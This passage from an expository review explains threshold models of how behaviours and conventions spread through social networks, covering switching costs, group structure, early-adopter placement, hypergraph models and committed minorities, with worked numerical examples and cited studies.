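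If the burden of keeping both behaviours is small enough, cohesive groups no longer block the new one. Yu and Choi prove that, among infinite networks where everyone has the same number of contacts, an endlessly branching tree is the least favourable to a new behaviour. When everyone has five contacts and the threshold is 40%, the behaviour spreads through the tree if r is 0.04 or less. It can therefore spread through every other infinite network with five contacts each, including the network of five-person groups that kept out any behaviour with a threshold above 20%.

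The same is true of East and West. With a cross-group share of 0.1, adding the new behaviour brings someone in West an extra 0.06 from contacts in East. If keeping both behaviours costs 0.05, everyone in West adds the new one, even though only 10% of their contacts have already adopted it. Once all their contacts can use the new behaviour, they drop the old one. Meanwhile, people in East have no reason to add the old behaviour, because it would bring them only 0.04.

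Choi and Yu (2019), in *Diffusion of innovations in finite networks*, calculated thresholds for cascades started by a single adopter on grids, random networks and networks with a few very well-connected people. When the cost of keeping both the old and new behaviours was low, spread became easier on all three as people had more contacts, and as more of those contacts were tied to each other. When people could not keep both, having more contacts made spread harder on grids and on random networks where everyone has the same number of contacts. On random networks, some costs near the upper end of the useful range made spread slightly harder than if nobody could keep both.

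The option of using both behaviours can even allow a new behaviour to spread when its threshold is above one half. Oyama and Takahashi (2010), in *Contagion and Uninvadability in Social Networks with Bilingual Option*, consider a behaviour that is better if everyone uses it but riskier to adopt alone. In their example, two people who both use the new behaviour get 11 each, and two who both use the old one get 10 each. If they differ, the person using the old behaviour gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The new behaviour's threshold is therefore 5/9, so it can't spread from a small start if people must choose one or the other. If using both lowers a person's payoff by less than about 2.1 per contact, the new behaviour can spread from a small start on at least one network.

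Keeping both behaviours can help the better one spread because people who do so avoid the risk of a mismatch and use the better behaviour when they meet each other. It doesn't help a behaviour if the threshold is above one half because that behaviour is worse. When people who differ get nothing, as in the running example, keeping both never lets the worse behaviour take over from a small start.

### When people's costs and preferences differ

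The range in which nobody moves depended on everyone having the same switching cost. If the cost per period instead varies evenly from 0 to 0.3 across a well-mixed population, the average is still 0.15 but the outcome changes. When 45% have adopted at random, people with switching costs below 0.05 gain by joining them, which raises adoption to 54%. People with costs up to 0.14 then gain by switching too, and adoption rises to 71% and then 100%. Below 40%, adopters with low switching costs leave first, and the rest follow. The tipping point is therefore back at 40%, and mixed populations no longer persist. A few people with very low switching costs may affect the outcome more than the average cost does.

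Varying people's thresholds can raise the tipping point as well as lower it. Spreading them evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, as in the first section, lowers it from 40% to one-third, but spreading them between 0.4 and 0.8 raises it from 60% to two-thirds. When most people need to see a majority before they act, the few who are easily persuaded can't bring adoption up to the level at which the rest will follow.

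Berger, Efferson and Vogt (2021), in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale*, apply this to behaviours that benefit the environment, many of which are free-rider problems. Some people are still willing to contribute if others do, because they dislike being better off than those who make the effort. Their threshold is higher when contributing costs more and when they mind being worse off than others. People vary in these preferences, and the distribution of thresholds depends on both costs and preferences.

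Three hypothetical distributions of thresholds illustrate how the tipping point can rise with the cost of switching. For switching off the lights in a public bathroom, most thresholds are low and the tipping point is 10%. It is 50% for taking glass bottles to be recycled and 90% for avoiding flights. At 90%, tipping could add only the last tenth of the population, so the campaign would have to produce nearly all the change. If enough people refuse whatever others do, there is no tipping point. The percentages are not estimates, but they show why a campaign that worked for an easy behaviour may fail for a harder one.

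A campaign that lowers the thresholds of a random sample of people by a fixed amount tends to work less well when most thresholds are high to begin with, because fewer people in the sample start to act and more are needed to bring in everyone else. Berger and colleagues argue that a very effective campaign should concentrate on reluctant people and leave the willing to follow on their own, but this is risky if the reluctant are also the hardest to influence. Telling people how many others take part can backfire, because those who had overestimated the number may stop, which can lead others to stop as well.

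### Old behaviour that persists without a switching cost

A society with a strong need for coordination can keep a worse norm indefinitely even without switching costs, so the norm's survival isn't by itself evidence of them. De, Nau and Gelfand (2017), in *Understanding Norm Change*, vary how much of a person's payoff depends on matching others. If the old behaviour is worth 0.4 and the new one 0.6, and nothing is gained without a match, 40% of the population must adopt the new behaviour before it becomes the better choice. If only half of the payoff depends on matching, the threshold is 20%. If less than a third does, the new behaviour is better even for someone who adopts it alone.

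*Building a Sovereign Benchmark* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for institutions that have different running costs but face no separate switching cost. The fewer the initial adopters, the greater the benefit must be. In the running example, a benefit of 1 is enough if 40% have adopted, but it must exceed 4 at 10% and 40 at 1%.

Observers can try to distinguish the two causes by watching whether a mixed population changes. If everyone has the same threshold and sees the whole population, the need to coordinate pushes the population towards one behaviour or the other, while a switching cost common to everyone leaves the mix unchanged. This test is less useful in a population made up of groups, because cohesive groups also preserve differences in behaviour.

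### Taxing the old behaviour or removing it

*Strategic Inertia and Institutional Change* (Eshaghi Gordji, Berahman and Eshaghi, 2026) compares two policies a government could use to change people's behaviour, taxing the old behaviour or removing it, in a model where leaving the old behaviour carries a fixed cost. People choose with some randomness, but are more likely to choose an option the higher its payoff. The critical tax, at which they are equally likely to choose either behaviour, doesn't depend on how random their choices are. In the running example it is 0.05, which lowers the adoption threshold from 0.55 to 0.5.

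That result holds only if choices are random enough for the population to have a single equilibrium. The paper's numerical example doesn't meet this condition. The formula gives a critical tax of 0.5, but at that tax there are three equilibria, and in one of them about 99% of people still use the old behaviour. That equilibrium disappears only when the tax reaches about 2.3, so a government that set the tax at 0.5 could wait indefinitely for the change the formula predicts.

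For people who follow the threshold rule exactly, the tax needed depends on where adoption starts. In the running example, a tax of t lowers the adoption threshold to 0.55 − t. If half of a well-mixed population has already adopted, a tax above 0.05 brings in the rest. If nobody has, the tax must exceed 0.55. A small group of adopters on a line can spread the behaviour to everyone at a tax of 0.05, but the tax has to be 0.35 in groups of five where each member has one outside contact. In each case the government can drop the tax once everyone has adopted, because adopters don't give up the behaviour until adoption among their contacts falls below 25%.

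Removing the old behaviour makes everyone switch, whatever the switching cost, if nobody can evade the ban. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues conclude that removal always leaves people better off than any finite tax, because under a tax some people go on choosing the worse behaviour. But their measure of welfare leaves out the switching cost. In the running example, a complete change raises everyone's payoff from 0.4 to 0.6 per period, and this gain of 0.2 exceeds the switching cost of 0.15. If the switching cost were 0.25 per period, the same ban would still move everyone to the better behaviour but would leave them 0.05 worse off in each of the ten periods.

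## How many early adopters are needed, and how closely should groups be linked?

In the first section, a behaviour took over East but never reached West, because only a tenth of each person's contacts were in the other group. With more ties between the groups, people in West would see more adopters, but people in East would also see more non-adopters, so East would need more early adopters to tip. The number of early adopters a campaign needs therefore depends on μ, the cross-group share of contacts, and on where those adopters are. Except where noted, switching is free again from here on, and early adopters keep the behaviour whatever their contacts do.

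### An illustration with very many contacts

Take two groups of equal size, A and B, with all the early adopters in A. Suppose everyone has so many contacts that luck plays no part in how many of them have adopted. A member of A then sees 1 − μ times the share of adopters in A, so A tips when

(1 − μ) × (share of adopters in A) > q.

Once everyone in A has adopted, people in B see a share μ of adopters, so B tips when μ > q.

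If q is 0.4, μ has to be slightly above 0.4 for B to follow. Members of A then have just under 60% of their contacts in A, so just over two-thirds of A must adopt at the start, which is just over a third of the population. When μ is 0.5, people mix as if there were no groups, and 40% of the population must start. The right amount of separation reduces the number of early adopters needed by about a sixth. The reduction is proportionally larger at lower thresholds, and at a threshold of 0.2 the share needed falls from 20% to 12.5%.

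The behaviour can spread from A to B in this way only if q is below one half. A can tip only if 1 − μ exceeds q, and B follows only if μ exceeds q. Since μ and 1 − μ add up to 1, they can't both exceed q when q is one half or more.

Adoption can also spread through both groups if most ties run between them, as they do between shoppers and shopkeepers choosing a means of payment. Suppose μ is 1, so that people deal only with the other group. If just over 40% of A adopt, or just over 20% of the population, B tips first and then brings in the rest of A. This also works at higher thresholds, and at 0.6 just over 30% of the population is enough.

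### Two groups with twenty contacts each

Most people have so few contacts that chance can affect whether they adopt. *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion* (Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues, 2014) modelled 131,056 people in two equal groups, with an average of 20 contacts each. Ties were random, and a share μ of them linked the two groups. The early adopters were chosen at random from one group, A, and everyone else adopted permanently once more than 40% of their contacts had.

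Let a₀ be the share of A who adopt at the start, and let a and b be the final shares of adopters in A and B. The chance that a given contact has adopted is

x_A = (1 − μ)a + μb for someone in A, and
x_B = (1 − μ)b + μa for someone in B.

Let p(k) be the share of people with k contacts, and H(k, x) the chance that more than qk of those contacts have adopted when each has done so with probability x. This is a sum over every whole number m above qk, in which C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m contacts out of k:

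H(k, x) = Σ C(k, m) xᵐ (1 − x)ᵏ⁻ᵐ.

The final shares then satisfy

a = a₀ + (1 − a₀) Σ p(k) H(k, x_A) and
b = Σ p(k) H(k, x_B).

The adopters in A are the early adopters plus everyone else in A whose contacts bring them over the threshold. B has no early adopters, so all its adopters are of the second kind. The equations can be solved by starting with a = a₀ and b = 0 and recalculating both until they stop changing.

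These equations overstate the spread because they let two contacts each count as a reason for the other to adopt. Nematzadeh and colleagues also solved a version that leaves out a person's own influence when calculating each contact's chance of adopting, and its results closely matched their simulations.

When early adopters made up 10% of the population (20% of A), the behaviour hardly spread even within A, whatever the value of μ. At 13%, it spread throughout A if μ was low enough, but never throughout B. At 17%, it reached everyone over a middle range of μ. Below that range it spread throughout A but no further, and above it A had too few internal ties for the behaviour to take hold. The number of early adopters needed to reach everyone was smallest when μ was about 0.22.

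The lowest μ at which B follows hardly depends on the number of early adopters, because once everyone in A has adopted, it doesn't matter how many people started. The highest μ at which the behaviour still spreads rises with their number. If there are enough early adopters to tip a population without groups, extra ties between the groups never stop the spread.

The same pattern appeared in networks of other sizes, in networks with more than two groups and at thresholds up to about 0.5. A new belief system also spreads furthest at an intermediate level of linking in *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks* (2023), a model of competing belief systems.

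### Why having few contacts lowers the share

When everyone has 20 contacts, the early adopters needed make up between 13% and 17% of the population, compared with a third in the illustration. Suppose μ is 0.2 and 17% of the population adopt at the start, all of them in A. A person adopts once at least nine of their 20 contacts have. On average, only 27% of the contacts of someone in A have adopted, but about 7% of A's non-adopters have at least nine adopting contacts by chance. When they adopt, adoption in A rises from 34% to 38%, which brings more people to the threshold. If the same early adopters were spread evenly over both groups, only about one non-adopter in 300 would have at least nine adopting contacts.

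B tips in a similar way. When μ is 0.22, people in B have four or five contacts in A on average, but a few have enough contacts there to adopt, which makes it easier for their contacts in B to follow.

Luck matters less as people have more contacts. In a random network without groups, the more accurate version of the equations gives a critical share of about 24% if everyone has exactly 20 contacts and about 30% if everyone has 100. In *Threshold-limited spreading in social networks with multiple initiators*, Singh, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2018) simulated random networks of 5,000 people and found that the critical share approaches the threshold as contacts increase. The two are equal when everyone knows everyone. They also found a critical share for every threshold below 1, so enough early adopters can spread even a behaviour that no small group could spread.

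The low shares depend on early adopters who don't give up. In the 17% example, most early adopters see fewer than 40% adopters at first and would give up if they followed the threshold rule. About 55% of A, or 27% of the population, would then have to be adopters at the start for the behaviour to spread to all of A.

They also assume that everyone has the same threshold. In *Influence of initiators on the tipping point in the extended Watts model*, Hasegawa and Nishioka (2024) gave the contacts of early adopters lower thresholds than other people, and found that a population can then have two tipping points. At the lower one, the behaviour spreads among people who know an early adopter, and at the higher one it reaches the rest. A sudden jump in adoption may therefore come while a campaign is still far from the global tipping point.

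If people adopt a behaviour once a fixed number of their contacts have, rather than a fixed share, ties to non-adopters don't put them off, and the early adopters needed can be a tiny fraction of the population. *Generalized threshold-based epidemics in random graphs* (Garetto, Leonardi and Torrisi, 2016) starts from a formula for this case. In a random network of a million people with 100 contacts each on average, a behaviour that requires three adopting contacts needs about 940 early adopters, or 0.1% of the population. When the network has communities, Garetto and colleagues find that the number needed may depend only on the most vulnerable community, where the spread begins.

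### When the groups have different numbers of contacts

So far, both groups have had the same μ. But if members of A have many more contacts than members of B, the same ties can be a small share of A's contacts and a large share of B's. In the illustration with very many contacts, suppose that 5% of A's contacts are in B, while half of B's contacts are in A. A then tips when 42% of its members adopt, which is 21% of the population, and B follows because half of its contacts have now adopted, which is above the threshold. The share of A's contacts that are in A and the share of B's contacts that are in A no longer add up to 1, so A can also tip and B follow at some thresholds above one half.

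Curato and Lillo (2018), in *Optimal information diffusion in stochastic block models*, searched for the two-group network that needs the fewest early adopters. They kept the threshold at 0.4 and the average number of contacts at 20, but let the groups differ in density. In the best networks they found, the behaviour reached B when early adopters made up 26% of A, or 13% of the population. When the groups were equally dense, 13% was never enough to reach B.

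In these networks, people in A have about 28 to 34 contacts in their own group and two in B. People in B have two contacts in A and only two to eight in their own group. People in B are therefore easy to persuade, and they barely lower the share of adopters among the contacts of people in A.

The group in which a behaviour starts affects whether it spreads to the other. Curato and Lillo found that, with 17% of the population as early adopters, a behaviour starting in the sparse group never took over the dense one, though it could at a threshold of 0.2. The behaviour could also spread from the same 17% to everyone when nearly all ties ran between the groups, as in the example of shoppers and shopkeepers.

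### Whom to recruit

Well-connected people seem the obvious choice as early adopters because they influence many others and are hard to win over later. In random networks, Singh and colleagues found that choosing the people with the most contacts worked best, followed by choosing people from the network's most densely connected core, and then choosing at random. The core worked less well than the people with the most contacts because core members' contacts tend to be well connected too, and are therefore hard to persuade.

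Choosing well-connected people as early adopters makes it easier to tip A but no easier to reach B. *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* (Snyder, Cai and D'Souza, 2020) tested this strategy in the two-group model with a threshold of 0.4 and an average of 20 contacts per person. When some people had far more contacts than others, a small number of well-connected early adopters could set off a cascade that the same number chosen at random could not. But the μ needed to fill B was the same whoever started, and ranged from 0.20 to 0.26 depending on how unequal people's numbers of contacts were.

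If μ is below one half and all the early adopters are in A, adoption in A stays ahead of adoption in B, so B can reach full adoption only if A does. Because adoption is permanent, the order in which people adopt doesn't affect the final outcome. If A reaches full adoption, B therefore ends up as it would have if everyone in A had adopted at the start. This argument assumes that the two groups have the same distribution of contacts, so it doesn't apply to the networks in the previous section that need the fewest early adopters.

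Which early adopters are cheapest to recruit depends partly on whether people can go back to the old behaviour. Mittal, González-Novo López and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted incentives for social tipping in heterogeneous networked populations*, looked for the cheapest way to get 90% of 1,000 people to adopt a new behaviour by paying some of them to start. People differed in how much they liked the new behaviour and could return to the old one. Those with many contacts were more likely to return because they had more non-adopters around them. Among strategies based only on the network, paying these well-connected people was still cheapest when the population strongly resisted change, while paying people with few contacts was cheapest when it favoured change. When Mittal and colleagues made adoption permanent, paying well-connected people was cheapest in a wider range of cases.

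Paying people who already leaned towards the new behaviour was often cheaper still, but it worked less well when willing and reluctant people formed separate groups, because the behaviour took hold among the willing and didn't spread to the reluctant. Choosing people by their position in the network worked better in that case because it reached both groups.

Finding the smallest set of early adopters that will bring everyone in is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves it quickly for every large network. Como, Durand and Fagnani (2026), in *Intervention problems in the Linear Threshold Model*, study a more flexible policy, in which a planner pays to lower people's thresholds by any amount. They show that finding the cheapest plan means choosing the order in which people adopt, then paying each person only to cover any gap between their threshold and the support from earlier adopters.

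Suppose eleven people all know one another, with the running example's benefit of 1 and cost of 0.4. Adopting alone loses 0.4 per period, and each adopting contact reduces that loss by 0.1. Subsidies of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 get the first four people to adopt, and the fifth breaks even without one. The subsidies total 1.0 per period, compared with 1.6 for covering all four people's full costs. Choosing the best order in a large network is still NP-complete.

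### One group or many

Concentrating early adopters in one group reduces the number needed to tip it. Jackson and Storms prove this in *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* for large networks in which people have many contacts and early adopters eventually give up if too few of their contacts join. Suppose there are ten equal groups, people have 90% of their contacts inside their own group, and each person joins once 40% of their contacts have. A campaign can tip one group by recruiting about 4.4% of the population as early adopters, and four groups by recruiting 20%. If it scatters the same 20% at random, nobody sees enough adopters to join, and the early adopters give up too.

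Tipping four groups still leaves six without the behaviour. If the campaign went on to tip all ten, one after another, it would have to recruit about 39% of the population in total, because a group that has fully adopted the behaviour does little to spread it to the others. Scattering early adopters at random would take just over 40%. So when groups have few ties to one another and people have many contacts, concentrating early adopters greatly reduces the number needed to tip the first group but barely reduces the number needed to reach everyone.

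With stronger ties between groups, splitting the early adopters unevenly can work better than putting them all in one group or scattering them evenly. In the earlier example of two groups with very many contacts, if μ is 0.2, B never tips when all the early adopters are in A, and an even scatter takes 40% of the population. An uneven split needs only 35% of the population, with early adopters making up 44% of A and 26% of B. A tips first, and its adoption combines with B's own early adopters to tip B. B's early adopters have to keep the behaviour until A tips, although at first only about 30% of their contacts have adopted. *Impact of Community Structure on Cascades* (2016) reports that earlier studies of networks with communities typically found the same advantage in placing early adopters mainly in one group.

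Early adopters can also be split too unevenly between groups. *Optimal modularity in complex contagion* (Nematzadeh, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) simulated 160 groups of 160 people, with 19% of the population as early adopters. When every group had about the same number of early adopters, none had enough to tip. With moderate differences, the groups with the most early adopters tipped first and helped those with slightly fewer to tip, much as people with low thresholds started Granovetter's riot. With very large differences, some groups tipped but the rest had too few early adopters to follow. If all groups had exactly the same number, μ made no difference.

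The case for concentrating early adopters also depends on how strictly people follow their thresholds. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) compares early adopters placed at random with a cluster of neighbours. On networks where a person's contacts tend to know each other, the cluster did better when people rarely adopted below their threshold, but random placement did better when they did so more often, because a single adopter could then start the behaviour somewhere new.

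Real networks don't divide into neat blocks, so a campaign first has to work out which people form a group. Jackson and Storms simulated how a behaviour spreads through the social ties in 35 Indian villages, each with about 200 households and eight early adopters. Where the early adopters were placed made little difference at thresholds near 0.2, but random placement soon failed as the threshold rose. Using a standard method for finding communities to place them worked well up to a threshold of about 0.3. By 0.5, it produced only about half as much adoption as a method based on atoms, the sets of people who behave alike in every stable pattern. Above 0.75, most villages couldn't sustain any adoption, wherever the eight were placed.

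## What changes when people belong to several groups at once?

So far, "group" has meant a set of people who share many contacts. But a villager may belong to a household, a congregation and a savings club, each of which meets as a whole. Whether the club starts lending by mobile phone depends on how many of its members are ready to, and a list of who knows whom doesn't show who belongs to the club.

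### Why a group is more than its pairs

Suppose Ana has ten colleagues in her office and two friends in each of two separate circles, which makes fourteen contacts. If both circles have adopted a behaviour and the office hasn't, 29% of her contacts are adopters, so with a threshold of 40% she doesn't adopt, even though two of her three groups have. If only the office has adopted, 71% of her contacts are adopters, but only one of her three groups has adopted. Whether to count contacts or groups depends on where the benefit comes from. A new language is useful with each speaker separately, whereas a childcare rota works only if enough members of the same group join it.

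A hypergraph is a network in which each link joins all the members of a group, and a person can belong to any number of groups. Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading Dynamics on Higher-Order Networks*, warn against the usual shortcut of replacing each group with ties between all its members. Three friends who always meet together and three who only meet in pairs would produce the same triangle of ties. The shortcut can also add false ties, such as between people on the same mailing list who never deal with each other directly.

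### Two thresholds instead of one

*Dynamics of the threshold model on hypergraphs* (Xu, He and Zhang, 2022) gives each person a single threshold for the share of adopters across all their groups. *A simple model of global cascades on random hypergraphs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses two thresholds. A group becomes active when the share of its members who have adopted reaches the group threshold, θ. A person adopts when the share of their groups that are active reaches q, which now applies to groups instead of contacts. Adoption is permanent.

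Chen and colleagues describe the spread of information, and they call a group active when its members have become aware of the information through it. The model also fits a costly behaviour that a person must adopt in all their groups or none. Suppose the benefit of 1 is divided equally among a person's groups, each group provides its share only once it is active, and the running cost is 0.4. The benefit of adopting then exceeds the cost once more than 40% of the person's groups are active.

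A small example, adapted from one by Chen and colleagues, has eight people in three groups. Sam belongs to a club of five, a couple and a band of three. The other seven people each belong to only one of these groups. The early adopters are Sam's partner, the other two band members and one other club member. In this example, θ is 0.45.

1. Half of the couple and two-thirds of the band have adopted, so both groups are active. The club, at one in five, is not.
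2. Two of Sam's three groups are active, so Sam adopts.
3. Two of the club's five members have now adopted. That is 40%, which is too few, and the cascade stops with five adopters.

If θ were 0.4, the club would become active and its other three members would follow. A model based on contacts alone, with a threshold of 0.4, also predicts that they follow, because two of their four contacts have adopted. (The group's share is lower than theirs because it includes the undecided member.)

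If Sam belonged to three more groups, none of them active, only a third of Sam's groups would be active and Sam wouldn't adopt, even with θ at 0.4. The club would then stay inactive, because Sam is the only route into it. With each extra membership, the behaviour can spread to another group through Sam, but Sam becomes harder to persuade.

### When one adopter is enough

Chen and colleagues derive the condition under which a single adopter can start a global cascade in a large random network of groups. It extends the condition that Watts found for contacts. One active group is enough to persuade someone who belongs to k groups if 1/k is at least q, and one adopter is enough to activate a group of m people if 1/m is at least θ. Let v(k) be 1 for people who are this easily persuaded and 0 for others, and let w(m) do the same for groups. If p(k) is the share of people with k memberships, g(m)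 the share of groups with m members, and K and M the two averages, a global cascade is possible when

[Σ k(k − 1) v(k) p(k) / K] × [Σ m(m − 1) w(m) g(m) / M] > 1.

The first bracket is the average number of other groups that a member of a newly active group can activate. The second is the average number of other members that a newly active group can persuade, before accounting for those who need more than one active group. If every group is a pair and θ is at most one half, the second bracket equals 1 and the condition reduces to Watts's.

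When q is 0.4 and people join groups at random, the first bracket is at most 0.37, the same limit that ruled out cascades from a single adopter on Watts's random networks. But if groups have three members on average and θ is 0.1, the second bracket is about 3, and the product exceeds 1 when people belong to between about 0.6 and 1.5 groups on average. If θ is also 0.4, the product is at most 0.14. A costly behaviour can therefore spread from one person only if groups respond to a much smaller share of adopters than people do.

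Larger groups help the behaviour spread up to a point when θ is low, but hinder it when θ is high. At a θ of 0.1, the second bracket rises from 3.0 to 4.7 as average group size grows from three to five, because one adopter can still activate nearly every group and each group reaches more people. At an average size of fifteen, it has fallen to 0.6 because most groups are too large for one adopter to activate. At a θ of 0.4, it falls from 0.15 to 0.03 as average group size grows from three to five.

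A tiny change in θ can change the result. With groups of two on average, raising θ from 0.25 to 0.251 means that one adopter can no longer activate a group of four, and the second bracket drops from 1.35 to 0.81. Real groups probably don't behave so precisely. Like Watts, Chen and colleagues also found that cascades are possible over a wider range when thresholds vary.

Memberships per person and group size have interchangeable effects when a cascade starts from a single adopter, but not when it starts from more. Chen and colleagues set q to 0.18, θ to 0.1 and the average group size to three. Cascades were possible up to about 10 memberships per person when 0.1% of people were early adopters, and up to about 24 when 1% were. When they swapped the two thresholds and fixed the average number of memberships at three, the upper limit on average group size was about 9 with the smaller start and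 only 13 with the larger. A likely reason is that early adopters are people, not groups. When groups are small and easily activated, 1% of people can immediately activate about 3% of a typical person's groups, whereas a large group starts with only about 1% of its members having adopted.

### Where a simple average misleads

In Chen and colleagues' model, everyone reconsiders at the same moment. In *An Approximate-Master-Equation Formulation of the Watts Threshold Model on Hypergraphs*, Keating, Goh and Porter (2025) let people and groups reconsider at different moments, about once per unit of time on average. This difference in timing doesn't change the final level of adoption.

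Keating and colleagues compared two ways of calculating how adoption grows. The simpler method assumes that every non-adopter's groups are active as often as groups in general. The more detailed method tracks how many active groups each kind of non-adopter has, and how many adopters each kind of inactive group has. They tested both against simulations of 10,000 people, each in four groups of three, with 1% of people starting as adopters. The more detailed method matched the simulations closely, while the simpler one gave very different results.

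The simple average in effect gives every group a new set of members at each moment. A group with no adopters keeps getting another chance to contain some, so predicted adoption always reaches 100% eventually. In one test case, where a person needed two active groups out of four, Chen and colleagues' equations give a final share of about 1.3%, because most groups have no early adopters and never gain any. The simple average therefore leaves out the difficulty of spreading a behaviour from one group to the next.

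The detailed method reduces to three equations with no detectable loss of accuracy. They track the share of adopters, the chance that a non-adopter's group is active, and the chance that a member of an inactive group has adopted. They give a cascade condition of the same form as before. With q at 0.18, θ at 0.1 and an average group size of three, a vanishingly small initial share of adopters can cause a global cascade if people belong to no more than about eight groups on average. Eight memberships give a person about 24 contacts, whereas Watts's limit at the same threshold was 5.8 contacts. Having many contacts protects the old behaviour less when those contacts are in small groups that a single adopter can activate.

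Keating and colleagues also simulated the spread on two real networks, using invented thresholds. One came from face-to-face meetings among 242 people at a French primary school, and the other from computer-science papers by 57,501 authors, with each paper's authors treated as a group. The equations roughly matched the simulations on both networks. When the researchers randomly reassigned the scientists to papers, keeping the number of authors on each paper and the number of papers per person, the match became almost exact. The remaining error therefore came from which people share groups. The same people often appear together in several real groups, which rarely happens in a random network.

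### Members in common

Shared members can spread a behaviour into a group that scattered outside contacts would leave inactive. Suppose groups of five form a row, each sharing two members with the next, and q and θ are both 0.4. When one group has adopted, the two members it shares with the next make up 40% of that group, so it becomes active too. The two members it shares with the following group now have one active group out of two, so they adopt, and the behaviour continues along the row. With only one shared member, the next group stays at 20% and the behaviour stops. It also stops if the shared members each belong to a third group that is inactive, because one active group out of three is below their threshold.

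A behaviour can spread most easily when groups overlap only partly. Kim, Lee and Goh (2026), in *Optimality in group-driven social dynamics on hypergraphs*, simulated a million people who each belonged to six pairs and three groups of three. A person could pick up the behaviour from an adopter in a pair, or from a group of three in which both other members had adopted, and adopters later dropped it for good. Spread was easiest when about half of the possible pairs inside the groups of three were also pairs in the simulation. A pair inside a group of three helps to produce the two adopters needed to persuade the third member, but it can't also link that group to another one.

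Overlap also affects whether adoption jumps or grows smoothly. In *Hyperedge overlap drives explosive collective behaviors in systems with higher-order interactions* (2023), jumps disappear once overlap passes a critical level. *Disentangling the role of heterogeneity and hyperedge overlap in explosive contagion* (2025) reports that overlap makes group influence take effect earlier but does not remove the jump. The first result concerns overlap between groups of the same size, and the second concerns overlap between pairs and larger groups. *Loops, not groups* (2025) found jumps only where long loops of ties made transmission more likely, so groups alone are not enough to create a tipping point in these models.

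People can also belong to several groups by moving between them. Granovetter suspected that a little movement between clusters could spread a behaviour further than a lot of movement. Lamata-Otín, Malizia and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in *Group dynamics shape contagion onsets and multistable active phases under collective reinforcement*. In their model, people are in one group of three at a time and sometimes swap places, and adopters give up the behaviour at a constant rate. When two adopters together have sixteen times the influence of one, the behaviour takes hold most easily if people move about twice during the average time an adopter keeps it up. At that pace, each adopter needs less than half as much influence as when people move once in ten such periods. With constant reshuffling, each adopter needs a third more influence than at that pace, because adopters no longer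 stay together long enough to reinforce one another. Once people belong to enough groups at the same time, the behaviour can spread without any movement, and moving only makes spread harder.

### How one person can overturn a convention

Groups can also change how large a committed minority has to be. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) studies the naming game, in which people try to agree on a name for something. Each person remembers the old name, the new one or both. In each round, one member of a randomly chosen group says a name they know. If all the listeners know it too, the whole group settles on that name with probability β and forgets the other. If some listeners don't know it, they add it to their memory. Committed people always use the new name and never learn the old one.

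In simulations on the recorded contacts of 327 people at a French high school, a single committed person converted everyone in 95% of runs when β was 0.336. When β was 1, so that people always settled on a name they all knew, the committed person failed to convert the others.

Reluctance to settle helps a minority because people who are slow to settle remember the new name long enough to pass it on. Suppose one member of a group of three knows both names and the other two know only the old one. With probability 1/6, this person speaks and picks the new name, and the other two learn it. Otherwise the group hears the old name, which everyone knows, and the person who knew the new name forgets it with probability β. On average the new name gains 2/6 of a person and loses 5β/6, so it spreads from almost nothing when β is below 0.4. (This equals the threshold in the running example only by coincidence.)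 The limit is one-third for pairs and approaches one-half for very large groups. Once both names are widely known, the committed person's refusal to give up the new one can decide the outcome in its favour.

Iacopini and colleagues found that when 3% of people were committed to the new name, both names persisted at low values of β, where people settle too slowly for either to win. The new name took over at intermediate values, and the old name survived at high ones. The pattern was the same in data from schools, a workplace, a conference, emails and the US Congress. The range of β in which the minority won was wider where some groups were large, and it stayed wider after the researchers reshuffled people among the groups without changing the group sizes.

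When all groups were the same size, that range narrowed as groups grew from two members to five and widened again as they became much larger. This is because group size has two opposing effects. In a larger group, it is less likely that every listener knows the new name, but when they all do, an agreement converts more people at once. If half the population knows the name, the chance that all the listeners know it is 1 in 4 in a group of three and 1 in 16 in a group of five. Under a looser rule that requires only one listener to know the name, the highest β at which the minority wins rises steadily with group size, though the lowest still rises and then falls. So even in this one model, there is no general answer to whether small or large groups favour a minority.

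A lone person's success also depends on how many past interactions people remember. In a different model, *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) finds that a minimum committed share is necessary once people remember at least three. Remembering a name also takes no effort, whereas someone with a running cost of 0.4 loses by adopting a behaviour when only one of their ten groups is active, however often they hear about it. The naming game may therefore be a better guide to how people learn about a costly behaviour than to whether they adopt it. Estimates of the critical share outside such models range from 0.3% to 40%, according to *Contagion dynamics on higher-order networks* (2024), and a later section covers the evidence.

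### When a few must pay for everyone

In some groups, everyone benefits once enough members contribute, including those who don't contribute. *Threshold games and cooperation on multiplayer graphs* (Mikkelsen and Bach, 2016) gives the example of a dinner party where a certain number of guests must help cook or nobody eats. A guest's help makes a difference only if the others are exactly one helper short.

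Suppose each member of a group of five receives a reward of 1 if at least two members pay, and paying costs 0.4. If each of the others pays with probability x, the chance that exactly one of them does is 4x(1 − x)³. Paying is worthwhile when this chance exceeds 0.4, which requires x to be between about 18% and 32%. Below 18%, people stop paying altogether. Above 18%, the share of payers settles at about 32%, because beyond that point the others too often include at least two payers. Cooperation above the tipping point is therefore only partial, and about 48% of groups still have too few payers.

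No one contributes if the cost is more than about 0.42 of the reward. If the number of contributors needed stays at two, that limit falls as groups grow, because each person has less reason to contribute when more others could do it. At a cost of 0.4, a group of eight can't sustain any contributions.

These figures are for people who meet in random groups drawn from a large population. Mikkelsen and Bach then simulated 300 people in overlapping groups. Each person had a group that included all their contacts, and also belonged to each contact's group. A person contributed with the same probability in every group, and raised or lowered that probability depending on whether the contributors or the non-contributors they had met were doing better.

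Cooperation survived at higher costs when contacts were random than when people sat in a ring and knew only their nearest neighbours. On the ring, a person's groups consist largely of the same few people, so a run of bad luck in one group is likely to affect the others too. If the local share of cooperators falls below the tipping point as a result, people stop cooperating. A run of good luck can't reverse this, because outcomes don't vary when nobody cooperates.

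Mikkelsen and Bach describe this as a smaller effective population, meaning that people on the ring behave as if they belonged to a small, well-mixed population, where chance matters more. A rough index of its size is the number of a person's contacts and contacts' contacts, divided by one plus the share of their contacts who know each other. With four contacts each, the index is about 16 on a random network and 5 on the ring. Across the networks Mikkelsen and Bach tried, the index correlated at 0.7 with the effective size they measured.

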